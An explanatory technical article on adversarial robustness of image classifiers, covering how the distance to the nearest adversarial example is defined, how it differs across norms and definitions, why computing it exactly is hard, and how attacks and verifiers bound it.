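# Pointwise and expected adversarial robustness of classifiers

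## What is an adversarial example, and why measure the distance to one?

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to an ordinary one but that a classifier labels differently. In the standard case, a classifier labels a photograph correctly, then labels it differently after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice. The distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example is the classifier's *pointwise robustness* at that input. The average of those distances over the data is its *expected robustness*. Most research on these two measures studies image classifiers built from neural networks, which are functions composed of many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts their parameters to fit labelled examples.

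### Regions in a space of pictures

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write a classifier as a function f: ℝⁿ → {1, 2, …, k}, which takes a list of n numbers and returns the number of a class. For an image, the list holds the pixel values. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection in this field, consists of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Those numbers are coordinates, so the picture is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so every possible picture lies inside a cube.

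Since f gives each point of the cube exactly one label, it divides the cube into regions, such as all the points labeled "cat" or all the points labeled "truck". The decision boundary is the set of points where these regions meet. A typical network computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score, so the two highest scores tie on the boundary. A linear classifier's boundary consists of flat pieces, while a deep network's boundary can curve in ways too complicated to draw or list.

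An input must cross the decision boundary for its prediction to change. The shortest distance to that boundary depends on how we measure distance.

### Three ways to size a change

A perturbation δ is the list of changes, one per coordinate, that turns x into x + δ. A norm turns the list into a single size:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
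- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

For an input with only three coordinates and the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0), the L1 norm is 0.07, the L2 norm is 0.05 and the L∞ norm is 0.04. The three hardly differ. In 3,072 dimensions they come apart:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
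| One value moves by 1, the rest stay put | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Image files commonly store a pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a change of 8/255 is eight steps on that scale. Measured in L∞, the faint change to the whole picture is about thirty times smaller than the edit to a single value, but measured in L1 it is almost a hundred times larger. Whether a perturbation counts as "small" therefore depends on the norm.

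Pictures are not spread evenly across the cube, and most of its points look like static. The data distribution is the probability distribution that inputs are drawn from. Researchers usually assume that training and test examples are independent draws from this same distribution. The expectation of a quantity, written E[·], is its average over the distribution, weighted by probability. The q-quantile is the value that a fraction q of the draws fall at or below, so the 0.5-quantile is the median. If five inputs give the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, the mean is 4 and the median is 2.

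### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example". In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing its text. Serban and colleagues point out that this early literature allowed edits of any size, even changing every character in the message. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and looked for the smallest change to an input that would make a network misclassify it.

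For an image x and any label l other than f(x), they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that f(x + r) = l and x + r stays inside the cube. This problem is hard to solve exactly when f is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum, c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is a number that shrinks as the network's output moves toward l. They then searched over the weight c for a solution that changed the label. This procedure finds a nearby adversarial example, but not necessarily the nearest.

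It succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. One of the networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of images with 784 grey pixels each. It misclassified none of the training digits and 1.64% of the test digits, a good result for a plain network with two hidden layers. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, on a scale where black to white is 1) reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Multiplying 0.058 by √784 = 28 gives an average L2 distance of about 1.6.

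Random Gaussian noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as strong as the adversarial changes, caused errors on only 5% of the digits. Ordinary testing had missed the problem because adversarial examples lie close to almost every input, but in directions that random changes rarely take. For AlexNet, a well-known network for classifying photographs, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in a stored pixel value. In one set of altered photographs shown in the paper, AlexNet labelled every image "ostrich".

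Their digit experiments also include the opposite case, a linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights. Reducing its accuracy to zero took an average distortion of 0.14, more than twice what the network took. But the classifier also got 20% of the test digits wrong, so a large distance to the nearest change of label is not evidence that the label is right.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear score w·x to explain why such tiny changes work. Suppose every coordinate moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The L∞ size of the change is only ε, but the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of dimensions. With ε = 8/255, n = 3,072 and weights of size 0.01, the rise is 0.96. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions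 cancel, and the typical change is near 0.017, about 55 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them, and a single step of this kind changed the label that GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, gave to an image.

Whether linearity is the whole explanation is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the geometric reasons still mysterious and propose a different explanation. They estimated that the set of inputs a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently labels "cat" extends into roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A region that extends into nearly all the available dimensions passes close to almost any point, including pictures of dogs and airplanes. They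 derive this link between dimension and distance only for a toy model with ellipsoidal regions; for real networks, the evidence is a correlation across 18 networks.

### Counting the inputs that survive

The usual measure of vulnerability is robust accuracy at a radius ε chosen in advance. This is the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label at the input and at every point within distance ε of it. Evaluators cannot check every point, so they run attacks, which are algorithms that search for an adversarial example, and count the inputs on which all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues note, this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of those inputs.

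For CIFAR-10 the most common choice is ε = 8/255 in L∞, the faint change to the whole picture in the table above. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that tests defended networks at this setting with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score when someone finds an attack that does better. Some of its entries:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
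|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| First place | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples during training and fitting the network to them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the top-ranked network this way, using 300 million synthetic images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. The test pictures are thumbnail-sized and fall into ten classes. More than a decade after adversarial examples were discovered, the best network labels about 94 out of a hundred of these pictures correctly, and an attack can make it mislabel about 20 of those 94 by changing each pixel value by at most eight steps.

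The typical defence is much weaker. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the AutoAttack accuracies of the 98 defended networks on that leaderboard and got 53.44%. Their accuracy on unaltered images averaged 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The highest robust accuracy it reports is 75.28%, for a variant of the first-place network known as MeanSparse. That is two points above the top entry, but the lead comes from a weaker attack. RobustBench lists the same variant at 73.10%, because a stronger attack broke more of its inputs.

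A radius of 8/255 may be too large for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy at this radius would level off near 90%, however much computing power was used. They then showed people the images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy also levels off at around 90%. They suggest that changing each pixel value by up to eight steps is enough to make roughly a tenth of the images stop looking like their original class. The study was small, but this explanation is plausible, and it means that a network that keeps the original label on those images is no longer clearly right.

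### Asking how far

The alternative is to measure, for each input, the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, without fixing ε in advance. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried to find this distance with their minimisation. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) named it pointwise robustness and defined other statistics from it, including the adversarial frequency, which is the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε.

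Knowing the distances is worth more than knowing one robust accuracy. Imagine two classifiers that both label the same five inputs correctly, with these L∞ distances to the nearest change of label, in steps of 1/255:

| | Distances | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier B | 3, 5, 20, 20, 20 | 60% | 60% |

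At ε = 8/255, classifier A looks perfect and B looks mediocre, but at 12/255 A's robust accuracy is zero. Both columns can be calculated from the distances, as can the column for any other ε, but a single column isn't enough to recover the distances.

The ranking of real defences also depends partly on the radius at which they are compared. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plotted robust accuracy against ε for networks from the leaderboard and found that nearly all of them changed rank away from the leaderboard's reference radius. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five positions with perturbations measured in L2. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, all ten networks shifted by at least two positions in L∞.

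The threshold still makes sense if ε marks the largest change that an adversary could make, or the largest that leaves a picture's meaning intact, because an input at distance 2ε is then as safe as one at distance 10ε. Bastani and colleagues took this view and disregarded adversarial examples beyond a cutoff of 20 steps in their experiments. The argument is sound when someone can justify the cutoff, but the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that even for CIFAR-10 no single cutoff suits every picture.

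Distances also take more computation to obtain. Robust accuracy needs only a yes or no for each input, while a distance requires minimisation. If the search stops early, it can overestimate the distance and make the classifier look more robust than it is. Finding an adversarial example at distance 5 proves that the nearest one is no farther than 5, but there could still be one at distance 1.

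## How is a classifier's robustness at a single input defined?

The obvious definition of pointwise robustness is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, but some inputs have no nearest one. The standard definition gets round this with an infimum, which for a set of numbers is the largest value that no member of the set falls below. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, write it as

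ρ(x) = inf { ‖e‖ : f(x + e) ≠ f(x) }

The set contains the size, in some chosen norm, of every perturbation e that changes the prediction at x. The formula does not use the correct label, so ρ is defined even for unlabelled data, as Etmann and colleagues point out.

Bastani and colleagues started from a yes-or-no test instead. They call f (x, ε)-robust if it gives every point within distance ε of x the label f(x), and they define ρ(x) as the infimum of the radii ε at which f fails this test. They used the L∞ norm, but in any norm the two definitions give the same number:

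- If a perturbation of size s changes the prediction, then f fails the test at radius s. So the infimum of the failing radii is no larger than the infimum of the sizes.
- If f fails the test at radius ε, then some perturbation of size at most ε changes the prediction. So the infimum of the sizes is no larger than the infimum of the failing radii.

### Why an infimum and not a minimum

Consider a classifier on the number line with f(x) = 1 for x above 0 and f(x) = 0 otherwise. At x = 1, the nearest point with the other label is 0, so ρ(1) = 1, and a perturbation of size exactly 1 changes the prediction. At x = −1, a step of exactly 1 to the right lands on 0, which has the same label, but any larger step to the right changes the prediction. There is no smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, but the infimum of the sizes that do is 1, so ρ(−1) = 1 as well. At x = 0, there are points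 with label 1 arbitrarily close by, so ρ(0) = 0, even though a perturbation of size zero does not change the label. A value of zero means that the input is on the decision boundary.

In practice the difference hardly matters. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) avoids it by counting a tie between the two highest scores as a change of class. Because a network's scores normally vary continuously, the set of points where the class changes then includes its boundary, so a closest point exists whenever the set is not empty. Counting ties leaves the distance unchanged unless the scores touch somewhere without crossing.

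If f is constant, no perturbation changes its prediction, so the set is empty. The infimum of an empty set is infinite by convention, so a classifier that labels every photograph "cat" has ρ(x) = ∞ at every x.

ρ(x) also depends on which perturbations are allowed. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) excludes perturbations that leave the input domain, because the classifier isn't required to label anything there. Excluding perturbations removes numbers from the set, so it can raise ρ(x) but never lower it.

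Suppose a classifier takes pictures with two pixels, a and b, and predicts 1 when b − a is above 0.5. From the picture (0, 0.2), the shortest L2 route to the boundary ends at (−0.15, 0.35), a distance of about 0.21. But pixels can't be negative, and the nearest valid picture on the boundary is (0, 0.5), which is 0.3 away. Early attacks clipped their results into the valid range, but here changing −0.15 to 0 gives (0, 0.35), which is well short of the boundary. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) instead includes the pixel limits as constraints when minimising the distance, which is still an easy problem for a linear classifier.

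### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes predicts one class where the score w·x + b is positive and the other where it is not. The exact formula for its pointwise robustness uses the *dual norm* of w, written ‖w‖\*, which is the largest value of w·e over all perturbations e of size at most 1. This is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score.

A perturbation e moves the score by w·e, which is at most ‖w‖\*·‖e‖ in magnitude. Reaching the boundary means moving the score by |w·x + b|, so e must have size at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*. A perturbation of exactly that size in the most effective direction reaches the boundary, and a slightly longer one crosses it. Therefore, for any w other than zero,

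ρ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

The most effective direction depends on the norm. In L∞, every coordinate moves by the full amount, as in the direction Goodfellow and colleagues used, so the dual norm is L1, the sum of the absolute weights. In L1, the coordinates share a single budget, and it is best to use all of it on the coordinate with the largest weight, so the dual norm is L∞. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the best direction is along w. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a formula for the nearest boundary point in all the Lp norms, crediting it to Melachrinoudis (1997).

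With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20:

| Norm for the perturbation | Dual norm of w | ρ(x) | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| L∞ | 7 | about 2.86 | about (0.14, 1.14) |
| L1 | 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |

The choice of norm can reverse a comparison between classifiers. A second classifier with w = (5, 0) and b = 5 also has a score of 20 at this input, and its robustness there is 4 in all three norms. It is as robust as the first classifier in L2, more robust in L∞ and less robust in L1.

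In high dimensions, the L2 and L∞ values of ρ(x) can lie much further apart. The L2 size of a perturbation is at least its L∞ size and at most √n times that, and the same inequalities hold for ρ. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55, so if ρ(x) is 8/255 in L∞, its value in L2 could be anywhere from 0.031 to 1.74.

The value of ρ also depends on the input scale. Bastani and colleagues' cutoff of 20 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, for example, is the same distance as 0.078 on the 0-to-1 scale. Readers therefore need both the norm and the input scale to interpret a reported value of ρ.

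By contrast, ρ does not depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying w and b by ten turns the score of 20 into 200 but does not move the boundary, so the distance to it stays the same. A large gap between scores is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself.

With more than two classes, each other class j has its own boundary with the predicted class i. For a linear classifier, Etmann and colleagues divide the gap between the two scores by the L2 norm of wᵢ − wⱼ, and take the smallest result over all j. The class with the nearest boundary may not have the second-highest score. If one class scores 2 below the predicted class and its weight difference has norm 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. Another class that scores 3 below, with a weight difference of norm 10, has a closer boundary, at 0.3. Deep networks generally have no such formula, so finding ρ for them is a separate computational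 problem.

### Moving from one input to another

A classifier's output jumps at its decision boundary, but ρ never jumps. If x and x′ are two inputs with finite robustness, then

|ρ(x) − ρ(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖

To see why, suppose first that f gives x and x′ the same label. Any point z that f labels differently from x′ is then also labeled differently from x, and by the triangle inequality, z is at most ‖x − x′‖ farther from x than from x′. Hence ρ(x) ≤ ρ(x′) + ‖x − x′‖, and the same argument works with x and x′ exchanged. If the labels differ, each input is a point that f labels differently from the other, so ρ(x) and ρ(x′) both lie between 0 and ‖x − x′‖ and differ by at most ‖x − x′‖.

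Mathematicians call a function with this property 1-Lipschitz. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) credits the L2 version to Liu and Hansen (2024). It also notes that a classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant except in trivial cases, because it is discontinuous by design. The property ensures that a small change to an input cannot change its measured robustness much. For example, rounding each pixel of a picture to the nearest of the 256 storable values moves it by at most half a step, so the picture's L∞ robustness also changes by at most half a step.

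When the predicted labels of x and x′ differ, the stronger inequality ρ(x) + ρ(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ holds. The straight line from x to x′ must pass a point where the label first stops being f(x). The part of the line before that point is at least as long as ρ(x), and the part after it is at least as long as ρ(x′).

A classifier can be much more robust at one input than at another, even when it labels both correctly. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Izza and Marques-Silva used a standard software library to fit a linear classifier to five points on a line: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. The classifier labels all five correctly, but its boundary is at about 0.6946, so its robustness is 0.295 at the point 0.4 and only 0.005 at the point 0.7. These two values add up to the gap of 0.3 between the classes. A boundary at 0.55 would have given each point a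 robustness of 0.15.

Izza and Marques-Silva also prove that no non-constant classifier on real-valued inputs is robust at every input, however small the radius. Between any two inputs with different labels, there are pairs of inputs that are arbitrarily close together but have different labels, and both members of such a pair have tiny values of ρ. Since some inputs always lie next to the boundary, the useful question is how far the inputs that actually occur are from it.

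### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Everything so far has compared the new prediction with the old one. But researchers use "adversarial example" in other senses too, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what the new prediction f(x + e) has to differ from. Write c(x) for the true label of x:

| Definition | x + e is adversarial if | True labels needed | Distance at a misclassified input |
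|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x + e) ≠ f(x) | None | ρ(x), which is usually above 0 |
| Corrupted instance | f(x + e) ≠ c(x) | The label of x | 0 |
| Error region | f(x + e) ≠ c(x + e) | The label of every point tried | 0 |

Each definition gives a distance, the infimum of the sizes of the perturbations that qualify. Prediction change gives ρ.

At a misclassified input, the other two distances are zero because the input is already an error before any perturbation. ρ can still be large there. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction passes any test based on changes of prediction. The corrupted-instance distance, on which robust accuracy is based, equals ρ(x) where the classifier is correct and zero where it is wrong.

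To illustrate the differences, suppose that the true label of a point on the number line is 1 above 0 and 0 otherwise, but the classifier puts its boundary at 0.2. It then misclassifies inputs above 0 and up to 0.2. The last row of the table shows a perfect classifier, with its boundary at 0.

| Classifier and input | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0.2, x = 1 (correct) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
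| Boundary at 0.2, x = −0.5 (correct) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Boundary at 0.2, x = 0.1 (wrong) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect classifier, x = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | ∞ |

Starting from −0.5, the errors begin at 0, before the prediction changes. The perfect classifier makes no errors, so its error-region distance is infinite, even though its prediction changes only 0.1 away. Diochnos and colleagues show that the definitions coincide when the classifier is right at the original input and small perturbations don't change the true label. Both conditions are reasonable for a correctly classified photograph and a faint perturbation, but they do not hold in general.

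When they fail, the gap can be large. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are strings of bits, with distance measured by the number of bits flipped. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when ten particular bits are all 1, but a classifier has learned a stricter rule that predicts 1 only if those ten bits and forty others are all 1. It is right on about 99.9% of random strings, because nearly all of them have true label 0. In a typical string, half of the fifty bits are 0, so changing the prediction takes about 25 flips, and the average ρ is 25. But flipping only the zeros among the ten bits that determine the true label makes that label 1 while the classifier still predicts 0, so the average distance to an error is about 5. Diochnos and colleagues found that a classic learning algorithm, Find-S, often produces such over-strict rules.

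A classifier can also have low robustness without making any mistakes. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, use the example of parity, where the label records whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so a classifier that computes parity perfectly has ρ(x) = 1 at every input, the lowest value possible for bit strings. When the radius is large enough to cover the whole input space, the best classifier is a constant one under the corrupted-instance definition, but the true labelling under the error-region definition (*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, 2023).

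Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing the definitions has produced claims that only appear to contradict each other. The dispute over whether accuracy and robustness conflict comes partly from this confusion. Tsipras and colleagues used a toy problem to argue that the two conflict. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, objected that the perturbations in that problem can change the true label. Their definition for perturbations that produce realistic images counts a misclassified image as adversarial only if the original label is still the most probable one for it.

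Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. prefer the error-region definition, which best describes what goes wrong when a classifier fails. It is also the hardest to use, because nobody has true labels for all the points around a photograph, so Wang et al. chose the corrupted-instance definition. The error-region definition is most useful in theorems about the limits of robustness, which take the true labelling as given.

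### When a small distance is not a fault

An input may lie close to points that truly belong to another class. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) illustrates this with four points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) is in class 0 and (−1, 1.1) is in class 1. On the right, (1, 0.9) is in class 0 and (1, 2) is in class 1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four correctly and gives both class-0 points an L2 robustness of 0.1.

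The left-hand point cannot fairly have a larger ρ, because its neighbour in the other class is only 0.2 away and the two have to share that gap. The right-hand point is 1.1 from its neighbour in the other class, and a boundary that rose to 1.45 on that side would give it a ρ of 0.55. The same value of ρ is therefore a defect at the right-hand point. Chowdhury and Urner conclude that the robustness required of a classifier should vary with the distance to the true boundary. Since that boundary is unknown, they suggest estimating the distance from how far away the nearest example of another class is, and requiring a constant label out to half that distance or less.

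If the nearest picture that really shows a different digit is at distance d from x, a classifier that labels both pictures correctly must have ρ(x) ≤ d. Requiring a larger ρ(x) therefore forces it to mislabel at least one of them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such pictures from MNIST digits, some by hand and some with an automated method. In one, a 3 became a 5 after changes to only 20 of its 784 pixels. The automated method found the closest training image of another digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and copied parts of the difference into the original. A picture counted as a success if more than 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label. With L∞ changes of up to 0.4, the automated method succeeded on 37% of the digits and the manual method on 88%.

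They then tested a network that is mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test digits, to give the digit's correct label to every picture within an L∞ distance of 0.4. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automated pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee was sound, and ρ was above 0.4 for most digits. But a change of 0.4 is enough to turn many digits into other digits, and the network still gave the altered pictures their original labels.

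*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured how close differently labelled pictures in standard collections are to each other. In CIFAR-10, the smallest L∞ distance between two training pictures from different classes is 0.212, nearly seven times the usual radius of 0.031. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training picture would therefore have a robustness of at least half that distance, 0.106, at every training picture. So the closeness of differently labelled pictures can't explain why an ordinary network changes its answer within 0.031.

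The distance between existing images with different labels is only a rough guide to where the true label changes, because an image can stop looking like a horse long before it matches any photograph of a dog. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 image of a horse stopped looking like a horse after changes of at most 8/255.

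## Can this distance be computed for a real network?

For all but the smallest networks, researchers usually cannot compute ρ(x) exactly, so they bound it from above and below. An attack finds an adversarial example, so ρ(x) is at most the distance to that example. An algorithm called a verifier proves that no adversarial example lies within some radius, so ρ(x) is at least that radius. For small classifiers of handwritten digits, the two bounds are often less than one pixel step (1/255) apart. For some traffic-sign networks, the average gap is about twelve steps.

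### Why the exact problem is hard

Most networks in this literature use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(z, 0) for an input z. A ReLU is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. As long as no ReLU switches between on and off, the network's scores are linear functions of its input, and the formula for linear classifiers gives the distance to the boundary. But each on/off pattern has its own linear functions, and the nearest adversarial example could have any of these patterns. A network with 1,000 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰¹. Many never occur for any input, but too many remain to check one by one.

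A cleverer method might avoid checking them all, but probably not in every case. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) credits Katz and colleagues (2017) with proving that deciding whether a ReLU network changes its label within distance ε is NP-complete. An adversarial example is easy to check once found, but nobody knows an algorithm that always settles the question in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

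A short construction shows why this distance is hard to compute. The satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where a clause is something like "a or b or not c". The construction uses a network with one input per variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true, and starts from the point where every input is 0.5.

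- For each clause, the network adds up the terms, counting "not c" as 1 − c. If the sum is s, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all are false.
- For each variable a, it subtracts a − ReLU(2a − 1). Between 0 and 1 this equals the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1.

Within L∞ distance 0.5 of the starting point, the total equals the number of clauses only at a point that satisfies the whole formula, and it is lower everywhere else. The network returns one label when the total equals the number of clauses and another label when it is lower. An adversarial example therefore exists within that distance exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding adversarial examples in every ReLU network would thus solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

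NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks aren't designed to encode logic problems. Bosman and colleagues point out that commercial solvers settle many practical cases in a reasonable time.

### Extrapolating from the gradient

The cheapest estimate pretends that the linear piece around x goes on forever. Two made-up networks with one ReLU each show how this can go wrong. Both take a single number x and keep their original label while the following gap between two scores is positive:

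- Network A: 1 − x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.2)
- Network B: 1 − 4x + 3.9·ReLU(x − 0.2)

Both gaps are 1 at x = 0 and widen to the left. To the right, A's gap shrinks slowly until x = 0.2, then four times as fast, and reaches zero at x = 0.4. B's gap shrinks quickly until x = 0.2, then very slowly, and reaches zero at x = 2.2. So ρ(0) is 0.4 for A and 2.2 for B.

Etmann and colleagues define the *linearised robustness* of a network with scores Ψ₁, …, Ψₖ and predicted class i as

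ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ i of (Ψᵢ(x) − Ψⱼ(x)) / ‖∇Ψᵢ(x) − ∇Ψⱼ(x)‖

The gradient ∇Ψᵢ(x) lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of the input. The linearised estimate uses the L2 formula for a linear classifier, with gradients in place of weights. At x = 0, the slope of the gap is −1 for A and −4 for B, so the formula gives 1 for A and 0.25 for B. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, since it overestimates A's robustness by a factor of 2.5 and underestimates B's by a factor of almost nine.

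Etmann and colleagues prove that the linearised robustness is exact if the scores are linear throughout the ball of radius ρ(x) around x. They add that real networks typically violate this condition, as A and B do, because the linear piece ends before the boundary. Even so, when they ran three attacks on 1,000 images for each of a series of MNIST and ImageNet networks, the median linearised robustness was close to the median distances that the attacks found, though this doesn't show that it was close to ρ itself. They had also trained all these networks with a penalty on large gradients, which may have made linear extrapolation more accurate than in ordinary networks. The estimate needs one gradient per class, so it takes very little computation for ten classes and rather more for a thousand.

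### Searching a single linear piece

Bastani and colleagues also use the linear piece around x, but without extrapolating beyond it. They first write the condition "the network gives this input the label ℓ" as a list of constraints. An ordinary layer contributes linear equations, and each ReLU contributes an either-or constraint: its input is negative and its output is zero, or its input is at least zero and its output equals its input. These either-or constraints make it intractable to find the closest point that meets all the constraints. Without them, the problem would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

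Their approximation fixes each either-or to the case that holds at x, so a ReLU that is on at x has to stay on. This confines the search to the linear piece that contains x, and the linear program finds the point on that piece closest to x in L∞ distance where another class has the top score. To save time, they try only the class with the second-highest score at x.

Any point the program returns is a real adversarial example, so its distance from x is never below ρ(x). It can be larger, because a closer example may lie on a neighbouring piece or belong to a class the program did not check. For networks A and B the program returns nothing, because the piece around 0 ends at 0.2 and neither network's gap reaches zero before that point.

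For any given input, most of the constraints are redundant. In a two-dimensional example with eight ReLUs, six of the eight constraints were redundant. Bastani and colleagues therefore start with a few constraints and add others only when the current solution violates them. This cut the time per MNIST digit from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

They compared the program with the older minimisation by Szegedy and colleagues on LeNet, a small network that labels 99.08% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They then retrained LeNet for two rounds on adversarial examples from one method or the other, and measured each network both ways. The table gives the share of test digits for which each search found an adversarial example within 20 of the 255 grey levels:

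| Network | Older minimisation | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the minimisation's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on the linear program's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The first row compares two searches on the same network and digits. The linear program found more than five times as many vulnerable digits as the other search, and since every example is real, the true share is at least 7.15%. A single step of the kind that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed found only one adversarial example among all 10,000 test digits. A weak search always makes a network look more robust than it is, and someone who relied on that attack alone would have called LeNet almost perfectly robust at this radius.

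The second row shows that a weak search can also mislead people who are trying to improve a network. Retraining on examples from the older minimisation removed a quarter of the vulnerable digits and produced the best of the three networks, when measured by that same method. Measured by the linear program, retraining changed hardly anything. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the examples that one algorithm produces. The 5.03% in the last row could reflect the same problem, because it was also measured with the method that supplied the training examples, though that network improved under the other search as well.

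By later standards, the linear program is a weak search too. On a CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% accuracy, it found adversarial examples within 20 steps for 61.5% of the images. The ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 0.0% robust accuracy at eight steps. The two networks differ, but it is much more likely that the program missed adversarial examples for most of the other 38.5% of images than that those images were all safe.

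### Attacks and the upper bound

An attack can move between linear pieces. Typically it takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and takes another. This only requires running the network forwards and backwards many times, so attacks work on networks far too large for any exact method.

DeepFool, an attack from 2016, repeats the linearised estimate until the label changes. On network B, it first jumps to 0.25, where the gap is still 0.195. The slope there is −0.1, so the next jump has length 1.95 and lands on the true boundary at 2.2. On network A, the first jump lands at 1, where the label has already changed, so the attack stops. The result, 1, is an upper bound on the true distance of 0.4. Repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 1 would find the crossing at 0.4, but with thousands of input dimensions this only finds the nearest crossing along one line.

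Many attacks were not designed to find the smallest distance. Researchers who measure robust accuracy at ε count an adversarial example at distance ε the same as one at ε/10, so an attack can use the full distance allowed. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found that several attacks in a popular software library continue to the full distance even after the label has changed. They wrote a simple alternative that takes very small steps, about a thirteenth of a pixel step in L∞, and stops as soon as the label changes. They then ran a second attack on the same image and kept the smaller distance. Taking the smallest result from several attacks is always valid, since each result is an upper bound on the true adversarial distance.

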